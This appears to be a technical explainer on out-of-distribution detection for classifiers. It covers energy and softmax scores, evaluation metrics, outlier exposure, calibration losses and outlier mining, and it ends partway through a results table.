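# Out-of-distribution detection with outlier exposure and inlier augmentation: when calibrating a detector helps and when it hurts

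## How a detector scores an input, and what it means to calibrate it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input to a trained model differs from the data used to train it. It matters most for classifiers, programs that assign each input one label from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier returns one of its labels for any image it receives, often with high confidence. A detector is a rule added to the classifier that flags some inputs, so that a person can look at them or the system can discard the prediction. Inputs are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the training distribution and belong to the trained classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set up the problem in the way most later work follows. Each input gets a score, and the test set includes images from another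 source to represent unexpected inputs.

Many detectors need only the trained classifier. Developers train others further on examples of inliers, which the detector should accept, and outliers, which it should reject. Whether this extra training helps depends heavily on which examples the developer chooses for each group and what they want the detector to catch.

### Three unfamiliar images

Suppose a hospital installs a skin lesion classifier trained on ISIC 2019, a commonly used collection of 25,331 images in eight disease categories. The classifier then receives three images. The first is a chest X-ray sent to it by mistake. The second shows a skin disease outside the eight categories. The third shows an ordinary melanoma, photographed with a new camera that renders colours differently.

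The X-ray and the unlisted disease are both cases of semantic shift. The input belongs to a class missing from the training labels, so every answer the classifier can give is wrong. The melanoma from the new camera is a case of covariate shift, because it looks different but "melanoma" is still the right answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. In its examples of covariate shift, photographs are replaced by cartoons, or handwritten characters by typed ones, and the label stays the same. Under semantic shift, the paper says, the model has "no hope of reaching a correct label".

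Semantic shift comes in degrees. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training images, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods, applies this distinction to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. It counts photographs of other objects as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are too varied for the test sets to be sorted by content, so the benchmark sorts them by how well existing detectors did. Detectors therefore find near-OOD images harder on ImageNet because of how the test sets were sorted.

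Medical work has its own names for these cases. In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2022) call an unseen disease in the same kind of image a novel class, and an image of another organ or from another kind of device a modality shift. In an experiment nearly identical to the scene above, they trained a classifier on ISIC 2019 and tested it on chest X-rays, knee X-rays and retinal photographs as modality shifts, and on held-out skin diseases and pictures of healthy skin as novel classes.

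A chest X-ray differs from the expected images in both class and appearance, so a detector has many cues for flagging it. An unlisted skin disease may differ in little except the diagnosis. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*. They trained a classifier on ten chest X-ray findings and held out four others, including pneumothorax and cardiomegaly. Many detectors performed adequately on unrelated images, but none did significantly better than chance across all repeated trials on the held-out findings.

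The medical terms do not always match the general ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, includes a classifier that uses brain MRI to separate cognitively normal people from people with Alzheimer's disease. A CT scan of the same patient has the same diagnosis, so by the label rule it is only a covariate shift. But CT shows brain atrophy less clearly and calcification more clearly, and both matter to the diagnosis. *OpenMIBOOD* classes CT as near-OOD, on the grounds that nobody should expect the classifier to work on it, and counts a change from one MRI setting to another as a covariate shift. This rule is sensible, but it relies on a guess about where the classifier will fail, which is part of what the detector is meant to reveal.

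Researchers differ on whether the detector should flag the melanoma from the new camera. Zhang and colleagues would let it through, since a good system should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Cao and colleagues list "changes in data acquisition protocol" among the inputs to reject, alongside blurred images and wrong views. Gutbrod and colleagues hold that the answer depends on the application, and that where training data are scarce, catching such images may do more good than trying to make the classifier robust to them. I think these positions conflict only if the detector's purpose is ignored.

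A flag wastes a doctor's time if the hospital has already found the classifier to be as accurate on the new camera as before. Without that check, the flag may be the only warning that the classifier could be wrong.

A formal definition does not remove the choice. Zhang and colleagues call a distribution OOD when nearly all of its probability falls in a region where the training distribution has practically none. Read literally, that includes images from the new camera if no training photograph looks like them. Their benchmark instead goes by the label and counts such images as in-distribution. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count covariate-shifted images as OOD from the start. They also point out that the right response may be to discard the image, clean it or retrain the model, and that a detector with a single score cannot show which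 is needed. They prove that for almost any single score, there are two different distributions it cannot distinguish. The proof does not establish that working detectors confuse a changed appearance with a new class, but retests of outlier exposure, a method of training on collected outliers, give evidence that they do.

### From logits to a score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

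$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities as their score, the maximum softmax probability. A low value marks the input as suspect. The main alternative comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who skip the normalisation and condense all the logits into one number, the energy score:

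$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The detector treats inputs with low energy as in-distribution. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the largest logit dominates the sum. Liu and colleagues found that raising $T$ made detection worse, and they recommend leaving it at 1.

For three classes with logits (10, 2, 1), the exponentials are about 22,026, 7.4 and 2.7. The logarithm of their sum is just over 10, so the energy is about −10.0. For (2, 1, 1), the exponentials add up to about 12.8, and the energy is about −2.55. The last row of the table uses the first set of logits with 7 subtracted from each.

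| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | −10.0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.58 | −2.55 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | −3.0 |

To turn a score into a decision, the developer picks a threshold. With a threshold of −5, the detector accepts (10, 2, 1) and rejects the other two. A softmax detector with a threshold of 0.9 would also accept (3, −5, −6), because subtracting 7 from every logit in (10, 2, 1) shrinks every exponential by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Liu and colleagues set the threshold using only ID data, at a level that accepts a high fraction of ID inputs, so this step needs no outliers.

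The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. On familiar images, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two partly cancel. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the softmax score lose useful information. They compare an image from CIFAR-10 with a house number from the SVHN dataset, both fed to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The maximum softmax probabilities were nearly the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

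Over six OOD test sets, switching from softmax to energy cut the share of outliers that the CIFAR-10 detector wrongly accepted from 51.04% to 33.01%, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, ran both scores on an ImageNet classifier. Energy wrongly accepted fewer far-OOD images than softmax (38.39% against 51.45%), but slightly more images from the near-OOD set (60.58% against 56.87%).

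Liu and colleagues describe energy as "theoretically aligned with the probability density" of the inputs, and Narayanaswamy and colleagues repeat the idea, but it is better treated as an assumption. Under that assumption, a high energy means that the training distribution rarely produces such an image. Ordinary classification training depends on the logits only through the softmax, and the last row of the table shows that adding the same number to all of an image's logits leaves its softmax unchanged. A network could therefore shift each image's logits by a different amount, keep the same classification loss, and end up with almost any energies. Burapacheep and Li, the latter also an author of the energy score, prove that energy need not reflect the log-likelihood. In their alternative, the classifier's features and class vectors have fixed length, and under an assumed distribution of the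 features, the same kind of sum equals the features' log-density, up to scale and a constant.

*TriScore* (2026) points out that a trained network tends to give some classes larger logits than others, regardless of the evidence in a particular image. The energy therefore combines evidence about the image with a fixed offset for its class. *TriScore* corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

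Li and colleagues have a more basic objection to both softmax and energy scores, which is that they come from a network that learned only to tell the known classes apart. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify an airplane as one of them if the airplane shares the features that separate the two. A blurred animal that could be either will look uncertain even though it is in-distribution. The objection is sound, but it doesn't establish how often such cases arise. Finding that out requires a way to measure detectors.

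### Measuring a detector

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Energy can serve directly as the OOD score, while the softmax score needs its sign flipped. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and ranking every OOD input above every ID input gives 100%.

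AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it can be high even when the scores are absurd as measures of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC for separating noise from real digits was still 90%, because the real digits mostly scored even higher.

AUROC also doesn't show how a detector performs at the single threshold a user has to fix. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives an example with ODIN, a detector built on the softmax score. With one threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4.30% of the outliers from Tiny ImageNet, 11.40% of those from a set of scenes, and 50.92% of the SVHN house numbers, even though its AUROC on SVHN was 89.90%.

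Most papers therefore add a measure at a fixed operating point, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. Here the reader has to be careful, because "positive" can mean either group:

- If OOD is positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers.
- If ID is positive, FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID inputs.

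FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether ID images or outliers are the positive class. For example, a detector might give 100 ID images an OOD score of 1, 80 outliers a score of 8, and another 20 outliers a score of 0.5. A threshold between 1 and 8 accepts every ID image and misses 20 outliers, so the ID-positive FPR95 is 20%. To catch 95 outliers, the threshold must drop to 0.5, which also flags every ID image, so the OOD-positive FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC is 80% in both cases.

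In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) sorted earlier papers by whether they treat OOD or ID as the positive class. They classed the original outlier exposure paper as OOD-positive and the energy-score paper as ID-positive, and complained that papers using different conventions cite each other without explaining the difference. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, treats ID as positive, as does the more recent *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *OpenOOD* (2022) also treats ID as positive, but its successor from Zhang and colleagues treats OOD as positive. Gutbrod and colleagues call OOD positive but define FPR95 at the point where 95% of the ID data pass. Comparing FPR95 figures from different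 papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines the metric.

AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on textures, the energy score missed fewer outliers than the softmax score at the 95% point (52.79% against 59.28%) but had a lower AUROC (85.22% against 88.50%).

### Two meanings of calibration

In most of machine learning, calibration concerns probabilities. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, as Becktor and colleagues note, and standard remedies rescale the logits to correct this.

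Narayanaswamy and colleagues use "detector calibration" to mean training a detector on specified inliers and outliers so that it accepts the inliers and rejects the outliers. The energy score is not a probability, even after this training, so an energy of −10 does not correspond to any particular chance that the image is OOD.

Achieving one kind of calibration does not guarantee the other. Suppose a skin classifier outputs how common each disease is in the training data, whatever the image. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated on ID patients with the same mix of diseases, but it detects OOD images no better than chance because a chest X-ray gets the same output as a melanoma. A detector can also separate ID from OOD images without error while its scores, read as probabilities, are badly off. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose a metric that rewards scores near 0 for every ID image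 and near 1 for every OOD image, and they note that this may be undesirable for someone who wants the score to express the probability of being OOD.

### The training objective

Detector calibration usually means adding terms to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. In the version that Narayanaswamy and colleagues use, the loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha \, \big[\max(0,\; E(x_{\text{in}}) - m_{\text{in}})\big]^2 + \beta \, \big[\max(0,\; m_{\text{out}} - E(x_{\text{out}}))\big]^2$$

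with each part averaged over its own examples. The classification loss is the ordinary one, which rewards the right label on the training images. The inlier term charges for any inlier whose energy lies above the margin $m_{\text{in}}$, and the outlier term charges for any outlier whose energy lies below the margin $m_{\text{out}}$. Past its margin, an example costs nothing. Narayanaswamy and colleagues set the margins at −20 for inliers and −7 for outliers, and both weights, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, at 0.1.

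The squared margin terms come from Liu and colleagues, who used the training images as inliers and a large collection of web images as outliers. They first tried a single term that enforced only a gap between the energies of the two groups. The gap held steady, but the energies drifted, and using two separate margins made training more stable. Their best margins for CIFAR-10 were −23 for inliers and −5 for outliers. The paper's main text swaps the candidate values for the two margins, but the appendix lists them correctly. Outlier exposure, the older method, has no inlier term, and its outlier term makes the softmax probabilities more equal instead of raising the energy.

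How a developer chooses the margins also matters. Liu and colleagues chose the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on validation data, which requires some outliers to validate on. Narayanaswamy and colleagues chose theirs for classification accuracy on ID data, reasoning that a hospital cannot know in advance which outliers it will encounter. This is a fairer test of a detector meant for unforeseen inputs, though accuracy on ID images is only an indirect guide to how well the detector will reject OOD images.

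Suppose an image has an energy of −10, such as the one with logits (10, 2, 1). If the developer labels it an inlier, its energy is 10 above the inlier margin of −20, so its unweighted loss is 10² = 100 and training pushes its energy down towards −20. If the developer labels the same image an outlier, its energy is 3 below the outlier margin of −7, so its unweighted loss is 3² = 9 and training pushes its energy up towards −7. The slope of a squared loss is twice the distance to the margin, so before weighting the downward push is 20 and the upward push is 6.

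The classification loss does little to constrain the energy. Adding 10 to each logit gives (20, 12, 11), which meets the inlier margin and leaves every class probability unchanged. The margin terms adjust what classification training leaves free, so the energies after calibration reflect the developer's examples as much as the training data. The network cannot lower the energy of every input, because that would increase the loss on the outliers. It has to learn features that differ between the two groups, and any feature that separates them will do. If all the outliers are grey X-rays and all the inliers are colour photographs of skin, colour is enough. A detector that relies on colour would catch the stray chest X-ray but could still accept the unlisted skin disease as an inlier.

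Either label has a drawback for the melanoma from the new camera. If the developer adds such photographs to the outliers, the detector learns to flag the new camera, including every image on which the diagnosis would have been right. The outlier term also raises the energy of ordinary melanomas to the extent that the network represents them in the same way as the new photographs. If similar images are in both the inliers and the outliers, in equal numbers and with equal weights, the two terms balance at an energy of −13.5, which is halfway between the margins and satisfies neither.

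If the photographs are instead used as inliers, the detector stops flagging them. But the inlier term acts only on the energy and doesn't depend on the disease, and the classification loss in the objective above covers only the original training images. The detector can therefore learn to accept photographs from the new camera without the classifier getting any better at diagnosing them, so wrong diagnoses can pass without the warning they would have triggered before.

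## The first outlier exposure experiments: real images against noise

Outlier exposure is an earlier and simpler way to calibrate a detector. The classifier learns its ordinary task on the training images, and on a separate set of outliers it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, hoping that the network would also be unsure about outliers it had not seen. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) had already trained classifiers to give even probabilities on outliers, but it used outliers generated by a neural network, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used real images and text.

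### The loss

Outlier exposure adds one term to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x_{\text{in}}) + \lambda \left[ -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x_{\text{out}}) \right]$$

with each part averaged over its own examples. Here $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class and $K$ is the number of classes. The bracket is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, and it is smallest when every class gets probability $1/K$. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

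Suppose a three-class network gives an outlier the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). The bracketed term is then 2.03. Its minimum is log 3, or 1.10, reached when the probabilities are equal. The gradient for each logit is its class's probability minus one third, so before weighting, training pushes the first logit down with a strength of 0.57 and each of the others up with a strength of 0.28.

The logits (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6) from the earlier table have the same softmax probabilities, so both give an outlier exposure loss of 5.67, even though their energies differ. Outlier exposure therefore affects the energy only indirectly.

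The loss can fail because equal class probabilities can also be the correct output for an in-distribution image. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side should get equal probabilities for all countries. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, outlier exposure trains the network to give them equal probabilities too, and the softmax score cannot separate them from photographs of the common side.

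### How Hendrycks and colleagues trained and tested

For most of the image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a network in the usual way. For the two CIFAR datasets and Tiny ImageNet, a low-resolution set of 200 ImageNet classes, this training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. They then fine-tuned a copy for ten more epochs with outliers mixed in, starting at a hundredth of the original learning rate.

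The classifiers for small images used auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures at 32 × 32 pixels. Those pictures were too coarse for the classifiers trained on Tiny ImageNet and on Places365, a set of scene photographs, so those classifiers used outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 categories. Text classifiers used sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

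Test outliers had to stay unseen during training. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, as *ATOM* (2020) notes, so Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the auxiliary set. They also removed the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories from ImageNet-22K. They chose $\lambda$ without looking at the test outliers, and for validation used outliers they made themselves, such as uniform noise, averages of two training images, inverted colours and images cut into 16 shuffled patches. They kept $\lambda$ low enough to have little effect on accuracy.

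The image tests use outliers from classes the classifier was not trained on. For the house-number classifier, for instance, the emoji test set leaves out number icons, and the set of photographed characters leaves out letters such as "O" that could pass for digits. Most of the test outliers also look very different from the training images, including textures, scenes and several kinds of artificial noise, so a detector can do well on them without recognising that the class is new.

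### Large average gains, with exceptions

The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability before and after exposure, averaged over all the test outliers for each classifier.

| Classifier trained on | Auxiliary outliers | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Tiny Images | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
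| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | WikiText-2 | 82.7 | 97.7 |

Outlier exposure cut the CIFAR-10 detector's false alarm rate on ordinary images from 34.9% to 9.5%, measured at the threshold where it catches 95% of outliers. The auxiliary outliers did not have to resemble the test outliers. Training the house-number classifier against natural photographs raised its score for detecting emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%.

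Despite the average gains, detection barely improved on some test sets of real images. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 64.7% to 95.7% against Gaussian noise, but only from 75.4% to 75.7% against CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set. For Places365, the hardest test was photographs from 69 other scene categories, where the AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1% and the false alarm rate stayed at about 87%.

Outlier exposure helped much more in other near-OOD tests. The CIFAR-10 detector improved from 87.9% to 93.3% against CIFAR-100, and the Tiny ImageNet detector improved from 72.8% to 97.9% against the other 800 standard ImageNet categories. In both cases the auxiliary and test outliers came from the same larger collection, which may have helped. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 is also part of Tiny Images, and the CIFAR-100 detector barely improved against it.

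In one of the text experiments, a classifier was trained on SST to label film reviews as positive or negative. Its test outliers included film reviews from IMDB, another sentiment dataset. A positive IMDB review belongs in the classifier's positive class, so by the label rule it is at most a covariate shift. Exposure to Wikipedia sentences raised the AUROC for rejecting IMDB reviews from 54.3% to 85.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a user who wanted the classifier to work on all film reviews would see it as a loss.

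Fine-tuning with outliers barely reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, raising the error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with outliers from the start lowered the error rate to 4.26% and the false alarm rate to 6.15%, but took more time and sometimes more memory. These error rates don't cover familiar classes whose appearance has changed, and Li and colleagues later found that outlier exposure can do serious harm in those cases.

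Hendrycks and colleagues also report better probability calibration. For CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19.4% to 9.3%. Half the test inputs were outliers, though, and every prediction on an outlier counted as wrong. A classifier can therefore improve on this measure just by assigning lower confidence to outliers, even if its probabilities on familiar images get no better.

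The method also works on models that are not classifiers. PixelCNN++ estimates how probable an image is, pixel by pixel. After training on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, which gave an AUROC of 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that requires a gap between the probabilities of CIFAR-10 images and outliers, and the AUROC rose to 75.8%.

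### Generated outliers did less well

The main competing method at the time was the 2017 method, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network learns to produce images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The GAN's images are meant to lie just outside the training data, because a toy experiment had suggested that nearby outliers give a classifier better boundaries than widely scattered ones.

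Hendrycks and colleagues ran the published code on a single network design. On CIFAR-10, the GAN's images raised the AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network with real outliers then raised it to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the GAN's images raised the AUROC from 67.2% to 69.3%, and the real outliers then raised it to 77.9%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the GAN. The 2017 experiments tuned the method separately for each test set, while Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings throughout, which may not show the GAN at its best. They also added the real outliers on top of the GAN training, so the experiment measures what the outliers add to that training, not how the two methods compare separately.

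*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) suggests a reason for the GAN's small gains. In a toy experiment, even after a lot of tuning, the GAN's points lay close to the training data but covered only part of the boundary around it.

### Why noisy copies fail

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the easiest outliers to produce, which were training images with added noise. The network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

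The inliers and outliers in this experiment show the same objects, such as trucks, and differ only in the noise. A network that assigns equal probability to every class for noisy images, and treats clean ones as before, has solved the training task completely. It has learned nothing about new classes, because none of the outliers belonged to one.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the loss rewards in general. They showed that the best possible network under outlier exposure gives class $y$ the probability

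$$p^*(y \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p(y \mid x, \text{in})$ is what an ideal ordinary classifier would output, and $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that the image came from the training set rather than the auxiliary outliers, given a mixture of the two in which $\lambda$ sets the proportions. The loss therefore trains the network to distinguish those two particular sets, using any cue that separates them.

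For example, a ten-class classifier might label a leopard "cat" with a probability of 0.95. If its auxiliary outliers were noisy copies of the training images, a clean photograph would look like an inlier, so $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ would be close to 1 and the probability of "cat" would stay near 0.95. If the outliers included many photographs of wild animals, $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ might be 0.2. The probability of "cat" would then fall to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27, and the detector could flag the leopard.

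The energy loss has the same weakness. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that its ideal energy moves from the outlier margin to the inlier margin in proportion to $p(\text{in} \mid x)$. In the earlier example, that probability is one half, so the energy balances at −13.5.

These results describe an ideal network on the kinds of image it trained on, so experiments are needed to find out how a real network performs on other kinds. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network only to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. Its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, and it separated the two perfectly. But its AUROC averaged 45.9% over seven other test sets, slightly worse than guessing. It gave most photographs of faces higher in-distribution scores than the CIFAR-10 images.

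They repeated the test with a subtler distortion, changing 10% of the pixels in each training image. The network again detected pure noise perfectly but averaged only about 53% on the other seven sets. Neither network was trained with class labels, so the experiments isolate the effect of the outliers from that of a classifier's own uncertainty. Heavily corrupted images did later work as outliers for medical classifiers, so some forms of noise can be useful.

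The cue that separates inliers from outliers can be much harder to see than noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if a developer shrinks the inliers and the outliers with different resizing methods, the network can learn to tell them apart by that difference alone. It then reaches 100% accuracy in training but fails on new outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same problem in text. When they didn't first process the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the training text, the network could find what they call "easy-to-learn cues", and the detectors were weaker.

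A detector can score well on held-out images from the auxiliary collection and still do poorly on other outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate network to distinguish CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, a large collection of web photographs. It scored 99.99% on OpenImages pictures it had not seen, but only 58.6% against CIFAR-100. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with no outlier training scored 89.6% against CIFAR-100.

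### How varied and how close the outliers should be

Real photographs work better than noise partly because they differ from the training images in many ways at once, so a single simple cue is less likely to separate them all. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with points in space. The inliers form a cluster around zero, and the auxiliary outliers form another. The best detector for these two groups is a straight boundary halfway between them. If the test outliers are on the opposite side of zero, they fall on the inlier side of the boundary and the detector misses all of them, which is a 50% error when the test has equal numbers of inliers and outliers. If the auxiliary outliers surround the inliers on every side, the best boundary is a sphere, and the worst-case error falls to zero, provided the clusters are tight.

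The distance between the auxiliary outliers and the inliers also matters. Suppose the inliers lie around 0 on a line with a standard deviation of 1, and the test outliers lie around 4 with the same spread. If the auxiliary outliers also lie around 4, the boundary is at 2 and the detector misses about 2% of test outliers. If the auxiliary outliers lie around 10, the boundary moves to 5 and the detector misses about 84% of test outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues prove a related result for inputs that an attacker has slightly altered.

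They also tested the idea on two existing methods that combine outlier exposure with training against such attacks. When they replaced the usual Tiny ImageNet outliers with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise, the CIFAR-10 detectors became notably worse at rejecting CIFAR-100, especially when the images had been attacked.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the effect of outlier variety by exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to a growing number of CIFAR-100 classes. They report the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. Their tests had one outlier for every five ordinary images, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%. The AUPR was 78.5% with 10 outlier classes, 85.1% with 30, and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes after that hardly raised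 it.

More classes would normally also mean more images, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so this test alone may not separate variety from size. Two other findings suggest that size was not the main factor. Cutting the Tiny Images outliers to 50,000 made almost no difference, and even the full experiments often used only about 1% of the collection. A CIFAR-100 classifier also hardly improved on the baseline when its outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 images too but only ten classes.

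The last result also shows that outliers can be similar to the training images and still work poorly. CIFAR-10 images have the same size, style and origin as CIFAR-100 images, so they offer few superficial cues. Ten classes may be too few for a classifier trained on a hundred varied classes. Ten CIFAR-100 classes did give the CIFAR-10 detector a fairly high score, so the number of outlier classes needed probably depends on the classifier.

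In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the loss toward the outliers that were hardest for the network. Detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on noise. Obvious outliers can still carry useful information, so later methods that select outliers from a large pool have to balance them against difficult ones.

### After Tiny Images

The collection behind the CIFAR results is no longer officially available. Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020) credits the discovery of slurs among the collection's labels to research by Abeba Birhane, then a doctoral student. The labels came from an automated process that used nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, according to MIT's apology as reproduced by The Next Web (2020). MIT judged the images too numerous and too small to check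 by hand. It permanently withdrew the dataset and asked researchers to stop using it, as Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels* reports.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) offer a cleaned subset called 300K Random Images in their paper's code repository. They removed pictures with divisive metadata and any that belong to CIFAR classes or to the classes of two scene datasets used for testing. This filtering is stricter than in the original experiment, which removed the CIFAR images themselves but could leave other pictures of trucks or cats among the outliers. Later work such as *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses this subset.

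Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages instead, and the near-OOD gain was much smaller than with Tiny Images. With Tiny Images as outliers, the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier against CIFAR-100 was 94.8%, compared with 87.8% for a plain classifier. With OpenImages, it was 90.0% compared with 89.6%. They attribute the generally better results with Tiny Images to the fact that CIFAR was drawn from it. Few developers will have outliers from the same source as their training data, so the OpenImages result may better indicate what they can expect.

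Outlier exposure still works with other outlier collections when the test images are plainly different from the training images. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used Tiny ImageNet as the outliers for CIFAR-10. The average AUROC rose from 90.6% to 97.5%, and accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.51%. Mahalanobis++, a newer detector that needs no outliers, reached 95.9% AUROC in the same comparison. All five test sets contain textures or scenes, so these averages don't measure how well the detectors handle near-OOD objects like those in CIFAR-100.

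## Choosing outliers from a large pool: hard, varied or clean

Web collections hold far more images than outlier exposure needs. Hendrycks and colleagues drew their outliers at random, and later researchers studied how to choose them. Some looked for outliers that are hard for the network, and some for a wider variety of outliers. Others tried to limit the harm from images in the pool that belong to the classifier's own classes.

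Most of their CIFAR tests use only far-OOD images, so better scores don't show that a detector would catch a new class that resembles the training classes.

### Mining the hard outliers

*ATOM* gives the classifier one extra class for outliers and uses the softmax probability of that class as the OOD score. Before each pass through the CIFAR training data, it draws 400,000 images at random from the pool, scores them with the current network and sorts them from lowest to highest score. The lowest-scoring images are the hardest, because the network gives them a low probability of being outliers. *ATOM* skips a fraction $q$ of the sorted list and trains on the next 100,000 images, so $q = 0$ selects the hardest quarter and $q = 0.75$ the easiest. Because each selection uses the updated network, images that have become easy tend to drop out.

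Random sampling wastes much of the pool. By the thirtieth epoch, a CIFAR-10 network trained on random outliers already gave most of the pool scores close to 1, so it could learn little from those images.

A mathematical example in *ATOM* explains why easy outliers add so little. The familiar data form a Gaussian cloud, the detector accepts everything inside a ball, and the hard part is placing the ball's centre. In one dimension, suppose the true centre is 0 and the detector accepts anything within 3 of its estimated centre. With few training points the estimate might be 1, so the detector accepts everything from −2 to 4. An outlier at 3.5 exposes the error because the detector wrongly accepts it, while an outlier at 50 doesn't because the detector already rejects it.

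A familiar image in the pool does harm when training treats it as an outlier. If the image lies at 2.5, the correct detector, centred at 0, accepts it and incurs a loss, while a wrong detector centred at −1 rejects it and incurs none. In the example, mining therefore keeps only the outliers in a band around the estimated boundary and drops those that are far from the familiar data or too close to it.

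The experiments varied $q$ with Tiny Images as the pool. The table gives the ID-positive FPR95, the share of outliers missed.

| Outliers used for training | House numbers (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | – | 2.65 | 51.50 |
| Hardest quarter ($q = 0$) | 0.07 | 2.24 | 44.38 |
| Skip the hardest eighth ($q = 0.125$) | 1.30 | 1.69 | 26.91 |
| Skip the hardest quarter ($q = 0.25$) | 1.36 | 2.34 | 32.43 |
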